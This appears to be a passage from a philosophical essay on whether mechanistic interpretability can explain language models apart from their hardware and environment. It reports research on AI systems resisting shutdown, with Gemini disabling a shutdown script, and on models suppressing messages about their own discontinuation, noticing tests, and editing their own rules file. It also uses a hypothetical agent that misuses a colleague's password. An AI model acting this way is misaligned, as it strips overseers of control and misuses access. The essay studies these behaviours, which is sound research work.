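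- It threatens the idea that two systems can be computationally equivalent. Suppose a perfect replica of a person differs from the original in one neuron, which has three stable states where the original has two. The replica's brain then performs some extra computations, so the two brains are no longer equivalent.
- It makes too many things into computers. A mixer tap gives water if either the hot or the cold supply is on, so it would compute OR.

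None of these seems decisive. People usually mention only the computation that interests them, which doesn't show that the others are absent. Two systems can be equivalent as adders even if one of them also does other things. A tap counts as a computer only if we drop Piccinini's requirement that the system's function must be to process digits, since a tap's function is to deliver water.

Piccinini himself gives a version of this reply. He grants that Shagrir's system carries out several computations, and says that the context determines which of them explains something. This puts him close to the externalists, since both need facts about the surroundings to single out one function as the one the system computes. They disagree about whether the system computes the other functions too.

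### The path can stay out of the explanation

Harbecke and Shagrir argue that an explanation can take a system's surroundings into account without tracing every cause that connects the two. They imagine that the marshaller spends some shifts in the tower, where two colleagues whisper "beep" into his ears and he presses buttons that raise the arms of a robot on the runway. The chain of causes is quite different, but he performs the same computation, and the same explanation covers it.

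Their main scientific example is David Marr and Ellen Hildreth's theory of vision, in which the visual system finds the edges of objects by detecting where brightness changes most sharply. Suppose the brightness along a line is 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50. The steps between neighbours are 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, and the differences between those steps are 10, 10, −10, −10. The switch from positive to negative marks the steepest change, between 20 and 40.

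This procedure finds edges because sharp changes in brightness usually come from the boundaries of surfaces or from changes in colour or lighting. Marr and Hildreth's explanation includes that fact about the world but not the route that light takes to the eye, so it would be the same for somebody who saw a photograph of a butterfly on a tablet.

Harbecke and Shagrir conclude that some computational explanations are not entirely mechanistic, because they depend on facts about the environment without describing a mechanism that links the environment to the system. They say it would be natural to require an explanation to mention the environment if the environment helps determine the computation, but they don't argue for this requirement in detail.

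In *On The Scope of Mechanistic Explanation in Cognitive Sciences*, Rusanen and Lappi reach a similar position by a different argument. To explain something by its context, mechanists describe a larger mechanism in space and time that contains it. Rusanen and Lappi argue that an account of why a task requires a certain computation describes no such mechanism, because it concerns how the task and its requirements depend on each other. Miłkowski objects that this is only task analysis. Rusanen and Lappi reply that such an account can explain if it describes how the requirements would change if the task were different.

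If somebody dictates a question to a chatbot and the software transcribes it correctly, the model receives the same text as if the person had typed it. An explanation of how the network finds the answer doesn't have to mention the microphone.

### Reading the output of a small network

The hand-built network that compares two pairs is ambiguous in the way Sprevak describes. It tests for an even or an odd number of 1s, depending on whether we read its output of 0 as "alike".

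Intervention tests don't help us choose. Suppose we change the last step of the algorithm so that C is 1 when B1 and B2 differ, and also change how we read the output. The new algorithm predicts the results of all the interventions as well as the old one did. Swapping 0s and 1s in the inputs makes no difference here, because if an even number of the four inputs are 1, an even number are 0.

The network's surroundings determine what we call the function it computes. If a psychologist records "alike" whenever the output is 0, the network is taking the test with shapes and faces. If we connect the output to a lamp that comes on for anything above 0, the same network controls a light with four switches, and flipping any one of them turns the light on or off. The two functions are opposites, so anyone who knows how the network computes one also knows how it computes the other. Researchers therefore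 lose no information about the mechanism by leaving out the surroundings.

### The token table

A language model's network also works only with numbers, because it scores numbered tokens. A table, usually in a separate file, matches each number to a piece of text, and the tokenizer uses the same table to convert incoming text to numbers.

Suppose token 812 is "Paris" and token 3,077 is "London", and somebody swaps the two entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary. No weight changes, and the network still produces the same output numbers for any sequence of input numbers. But if a user asks for the capital of France, the output is now "London". If the user asks which country London is the capital of, the output is "France", because the tokenizer now turns "London" into 812.

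The weights alone therefore don't determine which text a model writes, just as Claude couldn't tell from the weights of Ahmed's image networks what the classes were called.

We have good reason to count the table as part of a language model, though an externalist could use it to argue that what the model computes depends on something outside it. Explaining a network "from weights alone", in the loose sense, already allows a researcher to use the code that runs it, and this code can't handle text without the table. With the table included, the model has a definite function from the text so far to a score for each possible next piece of text, and we can say what that function is without knowing who is using the model.

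This may only move the problem, because a computer also stores letters as numbers, and somebody had to decide that 65 stands for "A". But nearly all computers share that convention, and the screen draws the letter. Piccinini's proposal works well here because the input and output devices are enough to settle which text went in and which came out.

Someone who knows the language can also work out much of the table from a large model's weights. A codebreaker can solve a simple cipher by studying which symbols are common and which tend to follow which. With the network but no table, she could generate long sequences of numbers and look for the same kinds of pattern. She would probably notice the swap of Paris and London, because the model's text would place "London" on the Seine. The four-input network has too little structure for this, so she couldn't find out from it whether 0 means "alike".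 Even with the language model, she could break the code only because she already knew English and some geography, which she didn't learn from the weights.

### Where the line falls in use

Shagrir's kind of ambiguity can still arise after we include the table. Suppose a model labels website comments as fine, rude or threatening. One site removes rude and threatening comments, and another removes only threatening ones. The sites use different cutoffs, as we did with 2.5 and 5 volts. On Harbecke and Shagrir's view, the model detects unpleasant comments on one site and threats on the other.

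A simpler description is that the model sorts comments into three groups and each site then applies its own rule. A researcher can explain how the network sorts them without knowing about either site, but she needs to know about the sites to say which mistakes matter. If the model confuses rude comments with threatening ones, the first site is unaffected because it removes both. The second site, which removes only threats, will delete comments that are merely rude or leave threats in place.

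### What the words are about

Some philosophers think meaning is the missing ingredient in these cases. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) argues that because a system can carry out several computations at once, we identify its computation partly by what its states mean. Sprevak also thinks computation requires representation, but according to Dewhurst, Sprevak means only a link between an entity and a content, which doesn't have to involve anyone who thinks.

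The token table provides this basic kind of meaning, since it links the number 812 to the word "Paris", but it doesn't link the word to the city. Fresco and Miłkowski likewise say that the way a larger system uses a gate may give the gate's voltages a kind of internal meaning, but that this doesn't explain how a symbol comes to stand for anything outside the computer.

Geiger and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a network's inputs and outputs already have meanings, and asking what the units in between then represent. They hold that a part represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the thing. In the four-input network, h3 and h4 meet these conditions for whether the last two inputs match. The two units represent that two faces have the same expression if those inputs describe faces,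 or that two switches are in the same position if they describe light switches.

According to an alternative view, conceptual role semantics, a state's meaning might consist entirely of its role inside the system. Geiger and colleagues mention this view without adopting it. It is hard to defend for the small network, because h3 and h4 have exactly the same role with faces as with switches. It is more plausible for a large language model, where the token for "Paris" is connected to thousands of others and hardly anything but Paris would fit all those connections. On this view, the model with the swapped table would still mean Paris when it printed "London", like someone typing on a keyboard with two keys swapped.

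Even then, whether a reply is true depends on more than the model. The weights, the code and the table determine that the model writes that Richard Feynman was born in Queens, New York, but they don't determine whether he was born there. To check that, we would have to look at the records of his birth. If the city renamed Queens tomorrow, the reply would be out of date, although the model and its words would be the same.

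## How far does a model's behaviour depend on its environment?

A model's surroundings can make a reply about Queens out of date, and they can also change what the model writes and does, especially when it works over many steps. Developers often run a language model as an agent, using a scaffold that lets it use tools, adds the results to its input and prompts it for its next action, sometimes hundreds of times. What an agent does late in a task therefore depends partly on what it received earlier from its tools, its users and other programs.

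### One response and a whole run

A model's response function, P(reply | text), is the probability that the model gives a certain reply to a certain text, where "text" means everything the model receives at one time. The weights, the architecture and the code determine this probability for every possible text, including texts that nobody will ever send. Random sampling doesn't change the function, since it already consists of probabilities. Rounding changes it slightly, as the 80 accounts of Feynman showed, so the weights, architecture and code fix it only up to numerical error.

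In a run of several steps, the environment answers each reply and the scaffold adds the answer to the text. Write E(next text | text, reply) for the probability that a certain text comes next. The probability of a particular run of two steps is then

E(text 1) × P(reply 1 | text 1) × E(text 2 | text 1, reply 1) × P(reply 2 | text 2).

A longer run adds more factors of both kinds. The weights determine every P but none of the E factors.

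Suppose an agent has to read a file. If the file server works, the agent reads the file and stops. If the server returns an error, the agent tries again in 80% of cases, and in the other 20% it uses a colleague's password to get the file. These percentages belong to the response function. The server's error rate, e, belongs to the environment. On each attempt the agent misuses the password with probability 0.2e and tries again with probability 0.8e, so the probability that it misuses the password at some point is

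0.2e / (1 − 0.8e).

If the server fails 10% of the time, this comes to about 2%, and if it fails 90% of the time, 64%. The model is the same in both cases, and a researcher who knew its response function completely would still need the server's failure rate to tell which figure applied. In a real run the 20% would probably change from one attempt to the next, because the second text contains the first error message. The response function still covers this, but the calculation is longer.

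A single response depends on the environment only through the text the model receives. If a message reads "access denied", the model responds in the same way whether a real server sent it or a researcher typed it. By Woodward's test, an explanation of one response may therefore leave out the environment, as long as it includes the text the model received.

Nobody can write out a response function in full, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten tokens. Researchers have to sample the function or find mechanisms that cover many texts at once. They also need to know something about the environment to choose texts that matter.

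### How a prompt can set the task

The staircase network outputs the state of the second switch when the first is off, and the opposite state when the first is on. Someone who could see only the second switch would say that the network sometimes copies it and sometimes reverses it, although the network's seven weights never change.

Language models do something similar with examples. After the lines "hot → cold" and "tall → short", a model will probably complete "early →" with "late". If the earlier lines are "hot → chaud" and "tall → grand", it will probably write "tôt", the French for "early". *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes this ability, called in-context learning, as performing new tasks from a few examples in the prompt without updating the weights.

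Researchers have found where a model stores some of the information about its task. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes the usual method. Researchers run the model on many prompts for one task and average one layer's activations at the arrows in those prompts to get a "task vector". If they then add this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model can still perform the task. The effect is strongest in the middle layers. The model's success without examples is good evidence that the activations, and not only the words of the prompt, determine which task it performs.

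It is less clear how task vectors arise. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* calls the mechanism poorly understood and conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) mentions experiments that separate recognising a task from learning one. Training data contain many pairs of opposites, so a model asked to give opposites probably only has to recognise the task from the examples. To follow a newly invented rule, it would have to learn more from the examples.

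The response function stays the same in both cases because the examples are part of the input text. A researcher could hope to explain from the weights how a model turns examples into a task. But the weights don't show which task a particular user has set, and a web page or email can also set an agent's task.

An agent can also write text that later affects its own behaviour. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, reports on an agent that could edit the file describing its personality and rules. The file changed 14 times in 30 days, and the agent made 12 of the changes, including deleting the phrase "eager to please". Its weights stayed the same throughout. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how the response function and the environment combine. The response function determines which edits the agent makes to a given file, and each edit changes the text that the agent receives next.

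### Changing twelve features of the surroundings

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how strongly such changes affect behaviour. They built 11 test environments in which a model can act on its own against norms or people's intentions, which they call unsanctioned behaviour. In one environment, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it filters spam and can discard a security alert about AI. Language models judged each run using a human-written description of the behaviour for that environment.

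The researchers varied 12 factors independently. They called six of them strategic because these would matter to an agent that weighed consequences. Examples are whether the model has a stated goal, whether its values conflict with those of the people around it, whether someone threatens to replace it and whether the misbehaviour would succeed. The six non-strategic factors include instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or consult people, the amount of irrelevant text and the date.

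One study collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted a formula in which each factor multiplies the odds of misbehaviour. Doubling the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2% and a 33% rate to 50%. Odds suit rare behaviour because a rise from 1% to 5% is much larger in odds than a rise from 50% to 54%.

Goals and instructions mattered most. When adding a goal or a conflict had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular environment, it made misbehaviour more common 92% of the time. Overall, strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behaviour, and the strategic share was between 30% and 70% for most models. That share did not clearly rise or fall with capability, although more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflicts.

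Whether misbehaviour would succeed made little difference to how the models behaved. Järviniemi and colleagues read this as some evidence against models being strongly driven by consequences, but they add that their environments conveyed the chance of success more subtly than conflicts or threats. Misbehaviour could also have harmless reasons. In an environment about buying computer chips, recent Claude models almost never disobeyed unless there was a conflict. When there was, they often failed to send an urgent email because they stopped to ask the user for clarification.

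Some effects depended on the model. Extra irrelevant text made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's models misbehave less, and it made almost no difference to Google's, so its effect cannot be stated without specifying the model.

The test environments are not typical of ordinary use. In the first versions the models usually didn't misbehave, so the researchers changed the environments until some did. But if researchers adjust a scene containing a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had nothing to do with it. To reduce this problem, the researchers tested their changes on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This makes the comparisons between factors fairer, but the rates of misbehaviour may still be very different in other environments.

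Models may also notice that they are in a test. The researchers looked for signs of this in models whose reasoning was consistently available, and found the most in the Claude 4.5 family. A goal conflict or a threat at most roughly doubled the odds that these models mentioned a test, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Adding a conflict may still affect behaviour partly by making the scene look artificial. The experiment measures the response function on test texts, whereas people want to know about real ones. If a model responds to the difference between them, accurate measurements can still be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

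### What a scaffold changes

The scaffold is the part of the environment that developers control most directly. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, finds that one offers the model no tools and another offers 35. The agents also differ in whether they give the model the whole history of the task or a condensed version, and in whether the user or the model controls each step.

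These choices affect which problems a model can solve. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five coding agents that all used OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same 300 software problems. The best agent solved 147 problems, but 184 were solved by at least one agent and only 52 by all five. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since the same agent can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the same research and file-reading tasks through three scaffolds. After excluding runs affected by a software fault, Starace found that Claude Opus 4.7's scores on the harder tasks differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds. One scaffold offered a different way of using the web, so the tools may account for part of the gap.

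*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows more clearly how a scaffold can have such an effect. Gringras put the same safety-test questions to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. The first scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. The second has another copy of the model criticise the model's answer, which the model may then revise. The third, map-reduce, splits the question into parts and sends each part to a separate copy of the model, called a worker. A final copy receives the workers' answers and the original question, and chooses the answer.

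ReAct and the critic each lowered the average safety score by less than one point, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. Most of the questions were multiple choice, but map-reduce's splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the workers answered open questions. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 contained marked options before the split, but no more than five did at any worker's position. Changing only the format moved scores on the same questions by about 5 to 20 points, though part of that gap may come from scoring the two formats differently.

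The scaffold therefore had its effect by changing the text the workers received. The effect also varied between models. One test checks whether a model goes along with a user who expresses a strong opinion. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user 16.8 points less often than when Gringras asked it directly, while Meta's Llama 4 resisted 18.8 points more often.

Gringras used simple scaffolds, and commercial ones add tools and prompts that could produce different results. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software, which may have introduced bias, but the map-reduce finding held when Gringras left that model out.

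### Why shares of variance don't settle the question

Jeong offers an estimate of how much of a model's behaviour comes from its environment rather than from the model itself. The Agora-12 experiments placed 720 agents based on four language models in a simulated economy, where they traded, negotiated and tried to survive. Jeong reports that an agent's starting placement explained up to 49.5% of the variance in behaviour, more than any other single factor.

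Variance measures how widely results spread around their average. A factor explains a large share of it if the average results for its different values are far apart compared with the total spread. The table gives an invented example of what can go wrong. It shows the percentage of runs in which each of two models misbehaves in each of two environments.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Model's average |
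|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Model B | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Environment's average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two models have the same average, so the model's share of the variance is zero. The environment's share is also zero. Statisticians assign all the variance here to the interaction, the part that depends on the combination of model and environment. But both factors matter, because changing either one alone changes the rate by 80 points.

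Now suppose the researchers had picked two similar environments, in which model A misbehaves in 90% and 88% of runs and model B in 10% and 12%. The overall average is again 50%. The total spread, which is the sum of each rate's squared distance from 50, is 6,088. If we replace each rate with its model's average, 89 or 11, the sum is 6,084. The model's share is therefore 99.9%, and the environment seems not to matter. But if the researchers add environment 2 from the table as a third case, the model's share drops to about 10%, even though neither model has changed.

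In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin compares genes and environments to two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, he says it would be absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and bricks. The analysis of variance avoids that comparison by measuring differences within a population, so its result depends on which genes and environments that population contains.

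Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, which lists the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The table of misbehaviour rates is a small norm of reaction for two models. It lets us predict how often model A will misbehave if we move it to environment 2, which we can't do from the shares.

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, adds that a cause has a definite strength only in comparison with some alternative. In his invented example, plant height varies far more with fertiliser than with breed, so the analysis of variance ranks fertiliser first. But if a farmer can afford either slightly better fertiliser or the best breed for the whole field, the fertiliser would add 3 units to the average height and the breed would add 5. A company deciding whether to retrain a model or alter its scaffold likewise needs to know what each available change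 would do.

Jeong's 49.5% has the same weakness, because it depends on which placements and which four models were in the simulation. "Up to" also suggests that it is the highest of several values, and Jeong does not show the calculation. The analysis of variance that Jeong does report tests how survival varied with the model and the language condition. The model was the stronger predictor, and language mattered only in combination with it. The analysis did not include starting placement.

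The clearest result in Jeong's study is another interaction between model and environment. Agents based on Mistral 7B survived in 95% of cases when their instructions gave them the role of a citizen, and in 15% when the role was a merchant. Agents based on Claude Haiku did about equally well in different roles. Jeong later describes the data as "case report-level reference material", because the simulation tested survival under pressure and established no baseline for normal behaviour. The study is reasonable evidence that circumstances can strongly affect how some models behave in one simulated economy, but it doesn't support a general percentage for how much behaviour depends on environment.

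A small share of the variance can be just as misleading. In Gringras's study, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in safety results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of test. Yet on the same questions, the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 changed by large amounts in opposite directions, which nearly cancel out in an average. Shares also tend to be small when each result is a pass or a fail, because most of the variance is then between individual answers. If a scaffold raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%, it explains only about 1% of the variance.

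Splitting variance can still be useful if researchers keep the interaction term and specify what they want to rank. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well agent leaderboard rankings would hold up in new tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of model-scaffold pairs scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of models alone, meant to hold across scaffolds, scored between 0.15 and 0.84 depending on the benchmark.

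Asking more questions helps very little. Let M be the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, and let S be the variance that comes from some models suiting some scaffolds better. With k scaffolds and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of a ranking of models is

M / (M + S/k).

Six of the nine benchmarks in one collection that Hardy and colleagues studied used only two scaffolds. If M and S are equal, reliability cannot exceed two thirds with two scaffolds. If environments 1 and 2 in the table were scaffolds, M would be zero, and adding more questions would not produce a reliable ranking of models A and B.

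### Can we explain the environment computationally?

Much of a model's environment lies outside its weights but can still be explained computationally. Scaffolds and tools are programs, and so are the test environments of Järviniemi and colleagues, who released their code. If a model's weights are public, as Llama 4's are, someone with enough time could calculate both the P and the E factors of a run by hand. We can already explain the low map-reduce scores in this way, by tracing how the scaffold splits a question and seeing that the options don't reach most of the workers.

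An explanation of a model's behaviour has to include any other models in its environment. If several hundred agents can post messages on a shared board, each agent's input may contain text that the others wrote, so nobody could predict what the group will do by following one agent alone.

Some parts of the environment are not programs, though. Users get impatient and rephrase their questions, prices rise, and servers fail because a cable breaks. We need psychology, economics or physics to explain these events, but apart from effects on the hardware, they affect the model only through the text it receives. We can therefore explain each of the model's responses computationally and take the text as given. To predict how often an agent will misbehave, we also need to know how often it receives each kind of text. We can estimate this from records of past use without explaining why users get impatient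 or prices rise.

P and E also both lack a standard for what counts as misbehaviour. In the tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, people had to write down what counted as unsanctioned behaviour in each environment before the judges could look for it. A model that hides a message from a chief executive may produce the same output whether or not the executive asked it to hide such messages, so we need to know what people wanted before we can say whether the model did anything wrong. This is true whether or not computational externalists are right that a model's surroundings also help determine which computation it performed.

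## What do these limits mean for the aims of mechanistic interpretability?

Whether an explanation can leave out the chip or the environment depends on its purpose. Both can usually be ignored when explaining how a network adds two numbers, but not when promising that an agent won't misuse a colleague's password. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have at least four aims: gaining scientific understanding, finding and repairing faults, predicting what a model will do with new inputs, and showing that a system in use is safe.

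### What each aim needs

Of these aims, scientific understanding needs the least information. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI has got better at predicting DNA and protein sequence data, but that people often can't understand the patterns it predicts and so learn little biology from them. He thinks interpretability can help. To learn how such a model works, a researcher needs its weights, architecture and code, and some inputs to try. In *On optimism for interpretability*, the company Goodfire claims that none of the information we need is hidden, because researchers have all of a model's weights, activations and attention patterns. That is nearly right for this aim, except for facts such as what an output stands for, which Claude couldn't find in the weights of the satellite photograph network. Complete access also doesn't guarantee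 understanding, as Jonas and Kording found when they recorded every transistor in the 6502 chip.

Repairing a fault requires finding its source, which may not be in the network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gives an example. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, mathematics problems and told it that it would shut down before it had finished them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Without examining the weights, the researchers read the reasoning Gemini had written out and concluded that what could look like self-preservation was confusion, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and let itself shut down. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied.

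The cause of the Thai greetings in Claude's English replies was not in the weights either, but a backdoor is.

Predicting one reply to a known text rarely requires facts about the machine or the environment, but predicting a run of many steps does require facts about the environment. Assurance requires facts about all the listed factors that determine a model's behaviour, because a promise about a system in use can fail at any level.

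| Aim | Weights, architecture and code | Inputs | Number format and machine | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | Needed | The range of inputs that the explanation covers | Rarely needed | Only to say what the outputs mean, or why the task calls for this computation |
| Finding and repairing faults | Needed if the fault is in the network | Those that produce the fault | Needed if the fault is in the server software or the chip | Needed to say what counts as a fault, and sometimes to find its cause |
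| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Needed | The new inputs | Needed for close calls | Needed for runs of several steps, not for one reply to a known text |
| Assurance that a system in use is safe | Needed | Every kind of text the system may receive | The formats and machines that will run it | Tools, permissions, users and a standard of harm |

One way to give an assurance while knowing less about the environment is to show that the model behaves acceptably whatever text it receives. If the agent in the file-server example never misused a colleague's password, the server's failure rate wouldn't matter. Gross and colleagues proved guarantees that cover every input, but only for tiny networks that pick the largest of a few numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, says in remarks quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he sees no realistic prospect of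 understanding messy systems like language models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

### A definition that stops at the model

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks. An explanation of a neural network belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

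A model-level explanation covers only the network, which takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model from a system, which is software that contains a model. Adding a rule for picking the next token is enough to turn a model into a system. More complex systems use tools, automatic prompts or several models.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Suppose somebody says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. The steps follow one another, but the explanation is not ontic because there is no aether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a well-known account of grokking, the late jump in accuracy that the adding network showed, is not ontic either, because it relies on a hypothetical measure of circuit efficiency.

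A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real atoms but describes no steps. This requirement also rules out explanations by correlation (ice cream sales and shark attacks), by general law (metals expand when heated) and by purpose (the heart's purpose is to pump blood). Proponents of this definition hope for explanations at Marr's top level as well as his middle one, but the definition seems to exclude the top level. Marr explained why a cash register adds by appealing to what shoppers expect of a total, which is closer to a purpose than to a chain of causes.

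An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The claim that h3 and h4 in the four-input network store whether the last two inputs agree is falsifiable because it predicts what will happen when we copy the values of h3 and h4 from one run into another.

The environment is therefore excluded by definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this a historical accident, because they think a causal-mechanistic study of whole systems is feasible but the field happened to form around methods for studying models. They acknowledge the limitation, writing "Though models may think, only systems behave". Explanations of a model are likely to fall short when the system around it uses repeated loops or combines several models. Groups of agents, like flocks of birds, may also have properties that nobody could find by studying one agent.

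Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave out the hardware for a different reason. They regard it as already understood. They place both the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them at Marr's bottom level, and hold that researchers know essentially everything about that level formally. They also describe experiments on networks as perfectly reproducible. This is true of the network as a mathematical object but not of the machines that run it, as Claude's missing tokens and the 80 accounts of Feynman showed. Researchers could in principle have worked out both effects from the code and the server's records, but nobody knew of them until something went wrong.

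Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to predict more than the network's answers. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own over a chosen collection of inputs. How close the match should be depends on what the explanation is for. Steering a model roughly requires less precision than guaranteeing its performance. Anyone who claims to have explained a network should therefore state the range of inputs, the precision and how precision was measured. A researcher studying a system in use would also have to state the number format and the server software.

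### What "the whole system" includes

Some philosophers think that AI safety requires mechanistic explanation. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) write that most research on explaining AI divides the problem into small pieces, with a separate method for each kind of question. One popular method, LIME, approximates a classifier with a simpler model to show which features of an input mattered for a particular decision. Other methods show a person what changes to her data would have led an algorithm to a different decision. Kästner and Crook accept that such methods are useful, but none of them shows how a network as a whole turns inputs into outputs, or how it will behave in new situations.

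Kästner and Crook recommend studying a large network as biologists study an organism, by looking for patterns, dividing the system into working parts, locating each function, and experimenting on the parts. Their example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. Researchers discovered that they could make CLIP misclassify an object by sticking a written label on it. For example, CLIP classified an apple labeled "phone" as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this, and a method that highlighted the label as important would not have explained why the label outweighed the apple in CLIP's classification. When researchers studied the network's units, they found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to written words about it. Knowing this makes the mistake easy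 to explain and to predict in other cases.

Kästner and Crook imagine a model with the same weakness scanning for weapons at an airport. Nobody can test every possible image in advance, so they think we also need an account of the model's internal organisation. They connect this with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires the people overseeing a high-risk AI system to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and be able to intervene.

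CLIP is good evidence that studying the inside of a network can help people see which tests to run. Anyone who thinks of putting a label on an apple can find the weakness in a minute without knowing anything about units, but most people wouldn't think of it. CLIP is weaker evidence that understanding the network is enough for safety. Kästner and Crook use "the whole system" to mean the structure that a network acquires in training, which Miłkowski would place at the isolated level. But the airport also has guards who decide which bags to open, a camera of a certain quality, and passengers who may learn what fools the scanner. Overseers would need to know about these too, and they couldn't learn about them by studying the network's units.

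### The case that networks are too big to explain

Other critics think mechanistic interpretability has the wrong goal. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, recommend spending less on it and assuming, for planning purposes, that it won't work.

Their first argument sounds like one about levels of explanation. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Large networks are also complex systems, so Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to start from higher-level properties. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many units and strengthens or weakens them to change a model's behaviour.

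These patterns are still inside the network. Representation engineering uses larger parts than single units or weights, but like mechanistic interpretability, it leaves out the chip and the environment. The disagreement is therefore about how to divide up the network. Woodward's test would show, for each pattern and each outcome, whether an explanation may leave out the individual units. The comparison with the weather doesn't settle this in advance, because researchers could describe the part a single weight played when Gao's sparse network closed quotation marks.

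Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are probably too large to explain briefly. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, whereas people want an explanation they can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, which would be about a billion times shorter. If so short an explanation captured what the model does, that would suggest nobody had needed such a big model. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

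The argument gives good reason to doubt that there is a short explanation of everything a model does. But most researchers want to explain one behaviour at a time, and such an explanation can leave out nearly all of the model's knowledge.

Rare cases are a more serious problem. A short explanation describes what usually happens, but Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that much of a model's size goes towards unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which is often where the danger lies. In the extreme case of a backdoor, a researcher could correctly explain how the model handles every ordinary text and still miss it. Such omissions matter a great deal for assurance that a model is safe, but hardly matter for scientific understanding, where explaining the usual case is an achievement.

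They also cite the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values. A unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to other kinds when researchers used a different collection of text. Google DeepMind's researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

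Some of this evidence fits the opposite conclusion equally well. Hendrycks and Hiscott list feature visualisation, which tries to show what a single unit responds to, among the failures of mechanistic interpretability. Kästner and Crook cite a similar criticism of the method as a reason for doing mechanistic work, because what a unit responds to doesn't reveal what it does for the rest of the network. Saliency maps don't show a network's parts or how they interact either. The Chinchilla result is a fairer example of a failure, since it came from the kind of study that Kästner and Crook recommend.

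The whole dispute rests on an assumption that nobody has established, that a model reasons by processes people can grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that researchers merely assume this, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the field depends on it. They call it the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong version holds that humans can understand everything important in such a model, and its weak version holds that they can understand most of it. They offer no argument for either version, but they say that a convincing case against even the weak one should lead researchers in the field to consider doing something else.

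### Smaller and larger ambitions

Research groups responded to these problems in different ways in 2025. The DeepMind team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for choosing work that can be shown to be useful on today's models. The team now starts with a concrete safety problem and picks a proxy task, a measurable task it can do now that should show progress on the real problem. It tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

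One reason for the change was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list, in the hope that each item will stand for something a person can recognise. For much of 2024 the team measured its progress by how accurately these networks reproduced the original activations, but it learned little from this because nobody could say how much accuracy would be enough. It learned more by trying to use them. The researchers had predicted that detectors built from these items would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did help people find things they weren't looking for, such as a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

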